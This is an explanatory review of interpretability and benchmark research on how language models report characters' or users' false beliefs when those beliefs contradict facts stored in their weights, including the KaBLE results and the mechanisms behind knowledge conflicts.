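# How language models attribute beliefs that contradict what they know

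## False beliefs about the story and false beliefs about the world

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training also stores facts in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that the network keeps after training. If someone asks a current model for the capital of Australia and gives it no other help, it answers Canberra from its weights. An answer of this kind is a *stored fact*. Models also read and write about people who are wrong, such as characters in novels, witnesses, pupils, and users with a mistaken idea. To handle such text, a model needs an *attributed belief*, which is something it says or implies that the person takes to be true. When the attributed belief contradicts the stored fact, it is not obvious what happens to the stored fact.

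Two sentences that look alike pose quite different problems here:

> Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red.
>
> Anna believes the capital of Australia is Sydney.

The sentence about the cup gives both colours. The cup exists only in that sentence, so the model learned nothing about its colour in training, and a writer could swap the two colours without making the sentence any odder. The sentence about Australia contains only the mistake, so if Canberra affects what the model does next, it has to come from the weights. Most experiments on how models track beliefs use items like the cup. These experiments don't test false beliefs about facts the model learned in training, though it is easy to read their results as if they did.

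### The classic test

The standard test of whether someone can attribute a false belief comes from developmental psychology, where Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published it in 1983. Children aged three to nine saw a character put an object in one place, then saw the object move to another place while the character was away, according to the abstract reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes the best-known version, in which Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Anne hides it under a basket. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the ball. Three-year-olds tend to say under the basket, where the ball really is, but by age five most children say the box.

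Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) turned this into a reading task in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*. Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen, Anna moves the book to a basket, and the passage breaks off at "Sean thinks the book is in the". In the control version, Sean watches her move it. Every passage mentions each location twice, and the 192 versions vary which location comes first and which comes last, so a model can't do well just by repeating the latest one. The score is the log probability of "box" minus the log probability of "basket". It should be positive when Sean missed the move and negative when he saw it. GPT-3 favoured the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the human readers who passed the attention checks. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief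 Reasoning*. Only 14 of them responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and the best again reached 74.5%. Those models were fairly small, and frontier systems do better on simple stories of this type. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 scores 90% on one set of short, rule-generated stories about where things are.

Even if a model got every such story right, that would be little evidence about how it handles Sydney and Canberra. Yang and colleagues point out that a false-belief story supplies two states of the world and lets the model choose between them. Neither the box nor the basket has an advantage, either, since both come from the prompt and nothing in training favours one of them for this particular book. Canberra, however, appears as Australia's capital many thousands of times in training text, so a model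 could keep a story's two locations apart and still slip towards Canberra.

The inference also fails in the other direction. The correct answer to "What does Anna think the capital is?" is the only city in the sentence about Anna, so a model can pass by copying it. The model would need the stored fact only if a second question asked for the real capital.

Work with children gives some reason to expect that what the reasoner already knows matters. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that three-year-olds do as well as older children when they do not know where the object is themselves. Their own knowledge interferes with the task. When children did know the location, though, they had learned it minutes earlier, so this result concerns a fact about the scene and not long-standing knowledge of the world.

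### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares this accumulating vector to a workspace.

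*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual account of how models recall facts. It studies GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward layers add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the representation of the subject's last token, "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final token of the prompt. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the relevant attribute, "Apple", from the subject's representation.

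Geva and colleagues tested this by intervening on the models. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward updates removed about 88% of the subject-related words they could read off the subject's vector, whereas cancelling attention removed less than 30%. The last step also matters, because just before it the right answer ranked only about thousandth among the words that best matched the subject's vector.

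Later work has complicated this picture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed it for GPT models but found that in small Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward ones. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers needed to retrieve a fact. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, and about four in five had a second, deeper route that also produced the answer. The researchers could not tell whether the models normally use these additional routes. If they do, blocking one route would not be enough to stop them from producing a fact.

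These studies all concern stored facts, and none of their prompts contains a believer, so they don't show how "Anna believes" affects the process. In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "The capital of Australia, according to Anna, is", the vector at "Australia" therefore cannot depend on Anna, and any effect she has must come later, around the read-out. In "Anna believes the capital of Australia is", her name comes first and could also affect the loading of the subject. Her name may thus affect different stages of processing in the two phrasings, even though they mean the same to a reader, so an experimenter would do well to test both.

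An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one token and one layer while processing a text. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from activations. *Activation patching* means running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those saved from another prompt, to see how the output changes.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in". If an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt moves the Colosseum answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the difference between the two. Probes support weaker conclusions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a property can be present in the activations as a leftover that no later layer uses. So if a probe detects "Canberra" while the model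 answers "Sydney" for Anna, it shows that the fact is present but not that it was competing for the answer. Patching comes closer to showing that, but what it tests depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether they are necessary. Backup routes can make a component look less important than it is.

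### Mistaken, ignorant, out of date, or just of another opinion

Anna, who thinks the capital is Sydney, has a false belief. Ben, who has never thought about it, is ignorant, so the right answer to "What does Ben think the capital is?" is neither Sydney nor Canberra. Yang and colleagues built a test around ignorance. In one story, a man throws a stick for his dog, the dog finds an injured person in the brush, and the man, who has seen nothing, calls the dog. The test asks what the man will do next. Human readers chose the action that fits his ignorance 92% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model in the study. This test is harder than Sally's because the text offers no alternative state of the world to pick, but the injured person is still a fact from the prompt.

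False belief and ignorance are easy to confuse in experimental results. In the experiment in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, children's looking behaviour was similar whether the character had a false belief or did not know. A test of false belief therefore needs a specific wrong answer that the character would give, because failure to give the right answer could also reflect ignorance.

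An outdated belief was true when the person formed it. Sally's belief is of this type, as is every belief in the classic test, so a solver can pass by naming the place where the character last saw the object. An equivalent belief about the world is that of a man who left Kazakhstan in 1995, has not followed the news since, and thinks its capital is Almaty, although the government moved in 1997. Plenty of training text names Almaty as the capital, so a language model's training supports the wrong answer as well as the right one. Sydney presents a similar problem because many people mistake it for Australia's capital. A careful experimenter would therefore add a character who thinks the capital is Perth, which is a less common mistake.

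A disputed opinion differs from both kinds of false belief. If Carla thinks Sydney is a nicer city than Melbourne, she contradicts no fact stored in the model, even if the model's usual answer is Melbourne.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives separate labels to several properties of 22,343 belief statements from 895 stories. These include whether the belief is true, who has access to the information, and whether a special condition applies, such as the passage of time. A belief is labelled true if it is true in the story, so the labels do not record whether it conflicts with anything in a model's weights.

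Some examples fit the scheme badly, and they show what an experimental item has to pin down.

Aristotle believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, which was false even when people accepted it. He is a flawed test case, though, because a model can recall his opinion as a stored fact, much as it recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia, without working out anything about his state of mind. It can't do this with an invented character.

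A child who thinks whales are fish may believe that they breathe water, which is a mistake about whales. Or she may use "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea, in which case she differs from a biologist mainly about a word. Asking her how whales breathe would help to separate the two cases. Capitals and dates make better test items than categories, because the answers depend less on how people use words.

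A novel may be set in a world where Sydney *is* the capital of Australia. A character who says so is right, and a model that answers "Sydney" to a question about the story has made no mistake. This is still a knowledge conflict, because the prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored, but the character is not mistaken. The sentence "Anna believes the capital of Australia is Sydney" does not show on its own whether it is set in a fictional world or the real one. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) draws the relevant distinction with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", in which the company presents the phasing-out as true while the writer leaves it open. Similarly, whoever writes the sentence about Anna asserts that she holds the belief, but makes no claim about Australia. A question about the real capital should therefore specify the real world. Otherwise,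 a model that has taken the passage for fiction will look like one that has lost the fact.

### Checking that the model knows the fact

All of this assumes that the model has learned the fact. If it has not learned that Canberra is the capital, then answering "Sydney" for Anna involves no conflict, and a failure to find Canberra among the activations is not evidence for or against suppression (the weakening of recall while the model answers for someone else). As a control, every study of the subject therefore needs to test the model on each fact alone, with no character in the prompt, and analyse only the items that this model gets right.

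Studies of recall routinely test only facts that the model knows. Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model, and Hochman and colleagues selected 2,000 for each of theirs. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), which introduced the KaBLE benchmark, includes direct fact verification alongside its belief tasks, so a model's knowledge can be compared with its belief attributions item by item. Comparing averages is not enough, because if a model knows 90% of the facts and answers 90% of the belief questions correctly, the 10% it gets wrong may all involve facts it knows.

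Results from one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often the topic occurs in training data. A small model may lack a fact that a large model recalls reliably.

The way researchers ask also matters, because a model that answers at once can fail to recall some facts stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models built for step-by-step reasoning recovered 40–65% of such facts when allowed to think first, against less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), this is partly because models mention related facts on the way to the answer, and these act as reminders. The knowledge check and the belief-attribution test should either both have reasoning switched on or both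 have it switched off. If only the knowledge check uses reasoning, some facts counted as known will not have been available in the test. An open question ("What is the capital of Australia?") is also a better check than a yes-or-no question, which a model can get right by guessing.

### Stated, derived and default attribution

How a belief is attributed matters as much as its content. "Anna believes the capital is Sydney" is a *stated* belief because the text gives its content directly. Sean's belief about where his book is must be *derived*, because the reader has to infer it from what he saw. People also derive beliefs from other beliefs. For example, they can conclude from Anna's belief that she would address a letter to the Australian parliament to Sydney.

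Most of the beliefs we attribute to other people are neither stated nor derived. Nearly everyone would say Anna thinks the capital of France is Paris, even though nobody has told them so. This is *default* attribution, in which we assume a character believes what we believe unless we have a reason not to. It may not even involve thinking about the other person's mind. *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* discusses the possibility that people attribute a separate belief to someone only once they notice that their perspectives differ, and until then just mark their own view as shared.

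When a story states a character's belief, a model can copy it without using the stored fact. Without relevant information in the story, it attributes the stored fact to the character by default. If a belief is unstated but related to a stated one, the stated belief and the default can suggest different answers. Anna's mistaken belief that Sydney is the capital is a reason to think she would also place the parliament there, but the default answer is Canberra, its actual location. Real people do hold such inconsistent beliefs, so "Canberra" is not necessarily wrong. But that answer alone does not show whether the model allowed for inconsistency in Anna's beliefs or mistakenly attributed its own knowledge to her.

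## Override, suppression and contamination defined

Suppose a model has read that Anna believes the capital of Australia is Sydney, and it answers "Sydney" when asked what she thinks. The answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the model's own recall of Canberra changed. To find out, an experimenter needs a comparison passage that mentions Anna and Australia in the same way but doesn't say what she believes the capital is. The baseline is how strongly the model recalls Canberra after reading that passage.

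In *override*, the model recalls Canberra as strongly as in the comparison passage, and Canberra competes with Sydney as the answer, but the model outputs Sydney. In *suppression*, the model recalls Canberra less strongly than in that passage. In *contamination*, Canberra influences the belief the model attributes to Anna, even though the text has established that she believes otherwise. In *frame separation*, the model represents Sydney as Anna's belief and Canberra as the fact, and the question determines which one it outputs.

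| Outcome | Behaviour | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Override | "Sydney" for Anna; the occasional error is usually "Canberra" | Full-strength recall of Canberra; weakening the support for Sydney brings Canberra back |
| Suppression | "Sydney" for Anna; errors scatter over other cities | Weaker recall of Canberra than in the comparison passage |
| Contamination | "Canberra" for Anna, or more probability on Canberra than the text warrants | Blocking the recall of Canberra makes the answers about Anna more accurate |
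| Frame separation | "Sydney" for Anna and "Canberra" for Australia, in either order | Both values present; altering one changes only the answers to its own question |

Override and suppression can't both occur on the same prompt, but a fact that the model recalls at half strength can still compete with the attributed belief, so an experimenter should report how much weaker recall has become. Contamination can occur with either, and it needs its own control because a model may put a little probability on any city. An invented country would work, since the model has no stored capital for it. If the model departs from Anna's stated answer 1% of the time for the invented country and 8% of the time for Australia, mostly towards Canberra, then the stored fact is contaminating its answers.

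Override is easy to confuse with frame separation because both leave the model's representation of Canberra intact. An experimenter can tell them apart by artificially strengthening that representation. Under override, enough extra strength makes the model say that Anna thinks the capital is Canberra, whereas under frame separation the answer about Anna doesn't change, because Canberra was never a candidate for that question.

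### One answer, several routes

Before a model produces a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The probability of a token is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit, so the odds between two cities depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(Sydney) / P(Canberra) = e^(logit of Sydney − logit of Canberra)

The scores below are invented.

| Case | Sydney | Canberra | Leader |
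|---|---|---|---|
| No belief stated | 6 | 9 | Canberra by 3 |
| A: the belief adds 5 to Sydney | 11 | 9 | Sydney by 2 |
| B: the belief weakens recall of Canberra by 5 | 6 | 4 | Sydney by 2 |
| C: the model recalls Canberra fully, then a later layer subtracts 5 | 6 | 9 − 5 = 4 | Sydney by 2 |

In cases A, B and C the odds are the same, about 7.4 to 1 for Sydney. Case A is override and case B is suppression, but comparing how often the model says "Sydney" and "Canberra" can't distinguish them. Case C has the same final logits as case B, but it is override by the definitions above because the model recalled the fact intact and lost it afterwards. Telling B from C therefore requires looking at earlier layers.

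Errors give an unreliable hint. Suppose Melbourne has a score of 5 throughout. It gets about 0.2% of the probability among the three cities in case A and about 24% in case B, which is why the table of signatures lists scattered errors under suppression. But this difference is informative only if the sentence about Anna leaves Melbourne's score unchanged. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so scores of 11, 9 and 5 produce the same behaviour as 6, 4 and 0. We therefore can't tell from the model's outputs alone whether a sentence raises Sydney by 5 or lowers every other city by 5.

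### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Most research on the inner workings of knowledge conflict uses prompts that assert something false without attributing it to a character. These studies test whether the model repeats the false claim or answers from its weights. The facts involved are stored in the weights, unlike those in stories about cups and boxes, which the prompt supplies.

Much of the work looks for *attention heads*. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head selects information to move between tokens. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with wrong capitals, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the false city 26% of the time and the memorised one 43% of the time. They found a head in layer 15 that favoured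 memorised capitals. When they multiplied its contribution by a negative number, the model gave the false city 86% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time.

That intervention resembles case B or C, since it reduces support for the true capital. It shows that weakening the stored answer can make a model follow its prompt, but not that models do this without intervention. The head also promoted geographical words in general, and the same adjustment failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains.

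In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The false company scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases, but both scores rose through the layers, to around 15 at the end. Because the true company still scored highly, this looks more like override than suppression, though ruling out some weakening would take a comparison with prompts that lack the false statement. Two attention heads in late layers supplied about 70% of the push towards the true answer. Unexpectedly, they did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

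If heads of this kind also act on belief reports, they would make the model less likely to answer "Sydney" when asked what Anna believes. Contamination could then occur, with the model answering "Canberra" for her, even if it recalled Canberra no more strongly than usual.

These early results come from small models and have generalized unevenly. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but only after repairing the test set, because GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the set's 10,000 prompts even without the false statement. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Wording mattered as much as heads did. When the prompt ended with a question instead of a repeated sentence, GPT-2 small gave the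 true answer about half the time, compared with 5% before, without any change to its activations, which suggests that much of the false statement's effect had come from verbatim repetition.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The models came from three families and had 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the prompt made a false claim in a single sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, base models followed it in 65–87% of cases and instruction-tuned models in 22–37%. When several sentences of invented detail supported the claim, both kinds followed it in 88–100% of cases. Much the same attention heads influenced whether models followed the prompt before and after tuning. In the base models, switching off the five heads that most favoured the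 prompt cut prompt-following by 31 to 83 percentage points, whereas switching off five memory heads raised it by only 4 to 25 points in the models tested.

If models have backup routes to a stored fact, as the work on redundant recall suggests, removing five memory heads may leave most of the recall in place. The asymmetry therefore may not mean that the prompt wins by gaining support, as in case A. The labels may also be unstable. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that "context heads" and "memory heads" can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

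Other work looks for a switch inside the model that selects between the two answers. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement with an instruction either to ignore it or to rely on it alone. They trained the model on this task and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model obeyed both instructions. The model got 95% of pairs right with the instructions written out. It got 83% right when they deleted the instructions and instead set the activation's position along one direction at layer 16. The same direction gave 73% in the instruction-tuned model without the extra training, and they found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

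Replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch which source the model used, yet the answer from the prompt did not become likely until after layer 24. So the model seems to select a source first and load the matching answer later, rather than choose between two answers that are already loaded. If the stored answer never reaches the end of the prompt, its extraction has been weakened, which is suppression, even though the fact may still be intact at the token "France". It would count as frame separation only if the model also kept the real value available for a question about it while answering from the prompt. A low score for the stored answer at the final token is consistent with both suppression and frame separation.

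Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. Qwen2.5-7B followed claims such as "The grass is definitely purple" in 90% of cases, but only 14% when the same claims were presented as unverified rumours. The researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked authority, then swapped the values along it between confident and doubtful prompts. The two resulting shifts added up to 68% of the original gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. A complete swap of behaviour between the two kinds of prompt would give 200%, so the direction accounts for only part of the effect. A direction learned from colours also transferred poorly to questions about what objects are made of, producing a shift of 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials.

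None of these experiments isolates suppression. The clearest behavioural evidence for it comes from prompts that offer no rival answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models could name, for example, the director of a film, but did not give that answer in over 60% of cases after reading an irrelevant passage. A passage about medieval poetry names no other director that could have displaced the correct one. The passage may have weakened recall, or the models may have treated it as the required source for the answer. If any text can weaken recall, a bare question about Australia is the wrong baseline for the Anna experiment. The comparison passage should be as long as the belief passage and should also mention Anna.

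Leakage also occurs in plain conflicts between a text and a model's stored knowledge, and it runs in both directions. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models instructed to use only the given text did worse when it contradicted their stored knowledge, and that models instructed to use only their knowledge did worse when a conflicting text was present.

### Whether a model can tell where its answer came from

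A record of where each answer came from would help a model keep Anna's view apart from its own knowledge. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) looked for such a record by testing whether a model's activations correlate with the source of its answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read a one-sentence document, answered a question about a stored fact, and then said whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. After reading "The capital of France is Tokyo", they typically answered "Tokyo" and named the document as the source. After reading a sentence about Canada, they typically answered "Paris" and named their own knowledge.

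(That second result sits awkwardly with the 60% that Cheng and colleagues found. Here the prompt told the models to fall back on their knowledge when the document was irrelevant, and most of them did. The loss of stored answers after irrelevant text is evidently not automatic.)

The researchers then edited the cache, the stored vectors that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, after the model had answered but before they asked about the answer's source. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the reported source, even though the models could quote the replacement. Replacing the cached vectors for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same words but a different document, changed the report every time. The models therefore relied on a trace left over from answering and did not check the document again. Pushing activations along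 a related direction during answering also changed the answer itself, switching 51–71% of answers towards memory and 73–85% towards the document, against the instructions in the prompt.

Afendulev and colleagues caution that the trace might record which source the model used, or only that a relevant document was available. If the document says "Paris" and the model answers "Paris" and credits the document, no one knows whether crediting memory would have been more accurate. A trace that distinguishes the document from memory also may not distinguish Anna from the narrator, since the claims of both appear in the prompt.

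### Do the findings carry over to beliefs?

There is a simple argument that studies of plain conflict have little to teach about Anna:

1. In a plain conflict, the prompt and the weights give rival answers to one question, so the model has to decide which source is right.
2. In a belief report, "Sydney" is the right answer about Anna whatever the capital of Australia is, so the model has no such decision to make.
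3. Where two tasks call for different decisions, models use different mechanisms.
4. Therefore the heads and directions that settle plain conflicts do not settle belief reports.

Premise 1 fits the experiments with claims about Messi and purple grass, but not those of Minder and colleagues, whose instructions tell the model which source to use. A model told to rely only on a text saying that London is the capital of France can answer "London" while retaining the fact that it is Paris, much as it can answer "Sydney" when asked what Anna believes while retaining the fact that Australia's capital is Canberra. Of the mechanisms described so far, the one Minder and colleagues found is the best candidate for one that belief reports also use.

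Premise 2 is logically correct, but a model may not follow it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested whether different phrasings of a falsehood change a model's own answer about the world. They used 3,462 facts and 19 kinds of phrasing, and for each of 16 models they analysed only the facts the model got right without the falsehood. Belief reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were significantly less persuasive than a random ranking of the phrasings would predict. Commands to remember the falsehood and appeals to authority were significantly more persuasive. So models treat a reported belief differently from an assertion, which supports the argument. But because the finding concerns only relative persuasiveness, it does not show that reporting a brother's belief has no effect on a model's factual answer. The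 researchers also did not ask the models what the brother believes.

Premise 3 seems to me the weak one... 

Copying is enough to answer the question about Anna correctly, and the heads that copy "London" in a plain conflict could also do that. Different tasks can use the same mechanisms. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with out-of-date photographs and with Python variables that keep an old value. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same middle-layer heads detected in all three tasks that a representation no longer matched the current state, and separate later heads retrieved the answer. Activation differences taken from the photograph prompts changed the answers to belief questions about as strongly as differences taken from belief prompts.

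However, those facts were all in the prompt, and the later heads retrieved an answer by attending to where it appeared. They could not retrieve Canberra this way because it was not in the prompt. Similar tasks also do not necessarily share mechanisms, as the poor transfer from colours to materials showed.

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated research system that tested models on characters' false beliefs about facts the models had stored. The system told models, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, and then asked either what James believes or where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy about the character's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy about reality stayed at 71%. Switching off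 three later heads cut accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%.

So the two abilities depend on different heads, at least in this small model. The rise to 100% could mean that the three later heads normally let the stored fact leak into the character's belief, which would be contamination. It could also mean that the damaged model mostly copied the city in the prompt, whatever the question. A model that always did this would score 100% on beliefs and close to zero on reality, and the damaged model's scores were close to that. The result also doesn't show whether these heads settle plain conflicts.

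An experiment could settle that using the direction Minder and colleagues found. The experimenter would first push the model along this direction towards stored knowledge on plain conflicts, just hard enough to restore the true answer, and then apply the same push while the model answers what Anna thinks the capital is. If the model switches to "Canberra", plain conflicts and belief reports share a control, and premise 3 fails for them. If it still answers "Sydney" for Anna, while the same push restores "Canberra" wherever the model had wrongly given "Sydney" as the real capital, then the choice between sources is separate from the choice between Anna and the world.

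## Reporting a false belief that the text states

When a text states what someone believes, a model only has to repeat it. Leading models of 2024 and 2025 still often answered questions about stated false beliefs incorrectly, mostly when the user held the belief. They made far fewer errors when the stated belief was true, so their knowledge of the world was affecting answers that should have depended only on the text.

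### The KaBLE benchmark

The preprint *Belief in the Machine* introduced KaBLE, a benchmark built from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects. Half are true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing a key detail (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*). Each sentence goes into 13 question templates, giving 13,000 questions. Some questions are about whether the sentence is true, others are about whether a person believes it, and a few are about what one person knows of another's knowledge, as in "James knows that Mary knows".

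In the first-person belief questions, the user says something like "I believe that humans only use 10% of our brains" and then asks "Do I believe that humans only use 10% of our brains?" In the third-person questions, James or Mary holds the belief. The right answer is yes whether or not the belief is true, so a model that always said yes would score 100%. The prompt never gives the truth about brains, so KaBLE tests facts the model has stored.

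Suzgun, Zou and colleagues published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models, meaning GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and those after it, acknowledged an average of 95% of false beliefs when another person (James or Mary) held them, but 62.6% when the user did. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the fall from true to false beliefs was 15.5% in older models and 1.6% in newer ones for James and Mary, but for the user it shrank only from 38.6% to 34.3%.

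The preprint reports average scores of 80.7% for third-person tasks and 54.4% for first-person tasks. These averages cover 15 models without separating older from newer ones, so their difference from the published 95% and 62.6% doesn't show a change over time. The preprint also allows a comparison within one model, GPT-4o, which scored about 87% on false beliefs in the third person and 64.4% in the first.

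The models did not know all of the facts involved. When asked directly, newer models correctly judged 91.1% of the true statements and 91.5% of the false ones, while older models correctly judged 84.8% and 71.5%. GPT-3.5 recognised fewer than half of the falsehoods, so many of the "false beliefs" it read did not contradict anything it would have said itself. The belief averages include such items, but for newer models their share is too small to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

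The published study includes o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1, so its newest models date from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The sizes of the gaps therefore describe older models, but the problem of how to interpret them remains.

### Correcting the user or misreading the user

GPT-4o's 64.4% score counts ambiguous replies as failures, so the remaining replies did not necessarily deny that the user held the belief. The preprint quotes replies such as "That's not entirely accurate". As an answer to "Do I believe that humans only use 10% of our brains?", this could mean either that the 10% figure is wrong or that the user does not really hold the belief. The preprint's scoring checks whether the reply contains the expected answer, "yes", so this reply fails on either reading.

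James Zou, the senior researcher on the study, has described the typical failure both as a correction and as a denial of the user's belief. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), he says that ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure for brain use is a myth. This corrects the claim but leaves open what the model takes the user to believe. He told Dolan that the model may reply with something like "you don't really believe that humans use 10% of the brain". Only this second kind of reply is a wrong attribution. Both examples are Zou's illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of reply was.

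Ordinary conversation gives a good reason to expect corrections. "I believe the meeting is at four" is mostly a cautious way of saying that the meeting is at four. If a colleague answers "No, three", nobody concludes that the colleague has misjudged what the speaker believes, because the correction only makes sense if the colleague thinks the speaker believes it is at four. People also hardly ever state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, because the answer is obvious. A listener will therefore look for another point to the question, and the natural guess is that the speaker is asking "Am I right?" "Does Mary believe the meeting is at four?" needs no such guess, because people ordinarily ask about other people's beliefs, and Mary isn't there to be corrected.

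This reading accounts for the gap between the results for the user and for Mary. It also fits the drop when the researchers changed "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe", which invites doubt about the belief. Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 94.2% of false beliefs under the first wording and 63.6% under the second. If a stored fact automatically interfered with reporting a user's contrary belief, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1 would probably not differ so much on the same sentences (94.2% versus 14.4%). Differences in how developers trained the models to respond to misinformation could produce that spread. Dolan reports that the researchers suspect a "corrective" habit from training that emphasizes factual accuracy.

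Some evidence bears on whether current models can tell what a speaker is doing with a sentence. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." As G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942, such a sentence may well be true but is absurd to assert, because asserting something implies that one believes it. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet. Adding the worksheet to the prompt raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. The same change raised their acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

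So these models respond to the difference between asserting a claim and voicing it, as the pragmatic reading of KaBLE requires. But the support for that reading is limited, because Zheng and colleagues found that the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in over 89% of their reasoning traces, and concluded that models apply a remembered rule about such sentences instead of working out the speaker's state of mind. The side gate is also an invented detail, so the models had no stored fact about it.

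The strongest argument for calling the KaBLE failures contamination is that the templates for true and false beliefs are identical. A model without the relevant knowledge would have no reason to treat them differently, so the stored fact must be influencing the answer somehow. Josep Curto, one of the outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, takes this view and says that models rank their own factual knowledge above recognition of the user's belief. Another, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, describes the same failures as a premature fact-check, in which the model answers a question about the world when the user asked about a belief.

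Contamination means that the stored fact changes what the model takes the person to believe. A stored fact can also affect the answer without doing this. A model that replies "That's a myth" has used its stored fact, but may still have attributed the belief correctly. On the available evidence, the first-person gap is better described as a failure to answer the question asked. The 15.5% fall for James and Mary in older models is a more plausible case of contamination, because there is less reason to correct an absent third party, though some of those replies may also have been comments on the facts. A false sentence is also less like ordinary text than a true one, and that alone could cause a few errors. Testing models on sentences about invented places would help to measure this effect.

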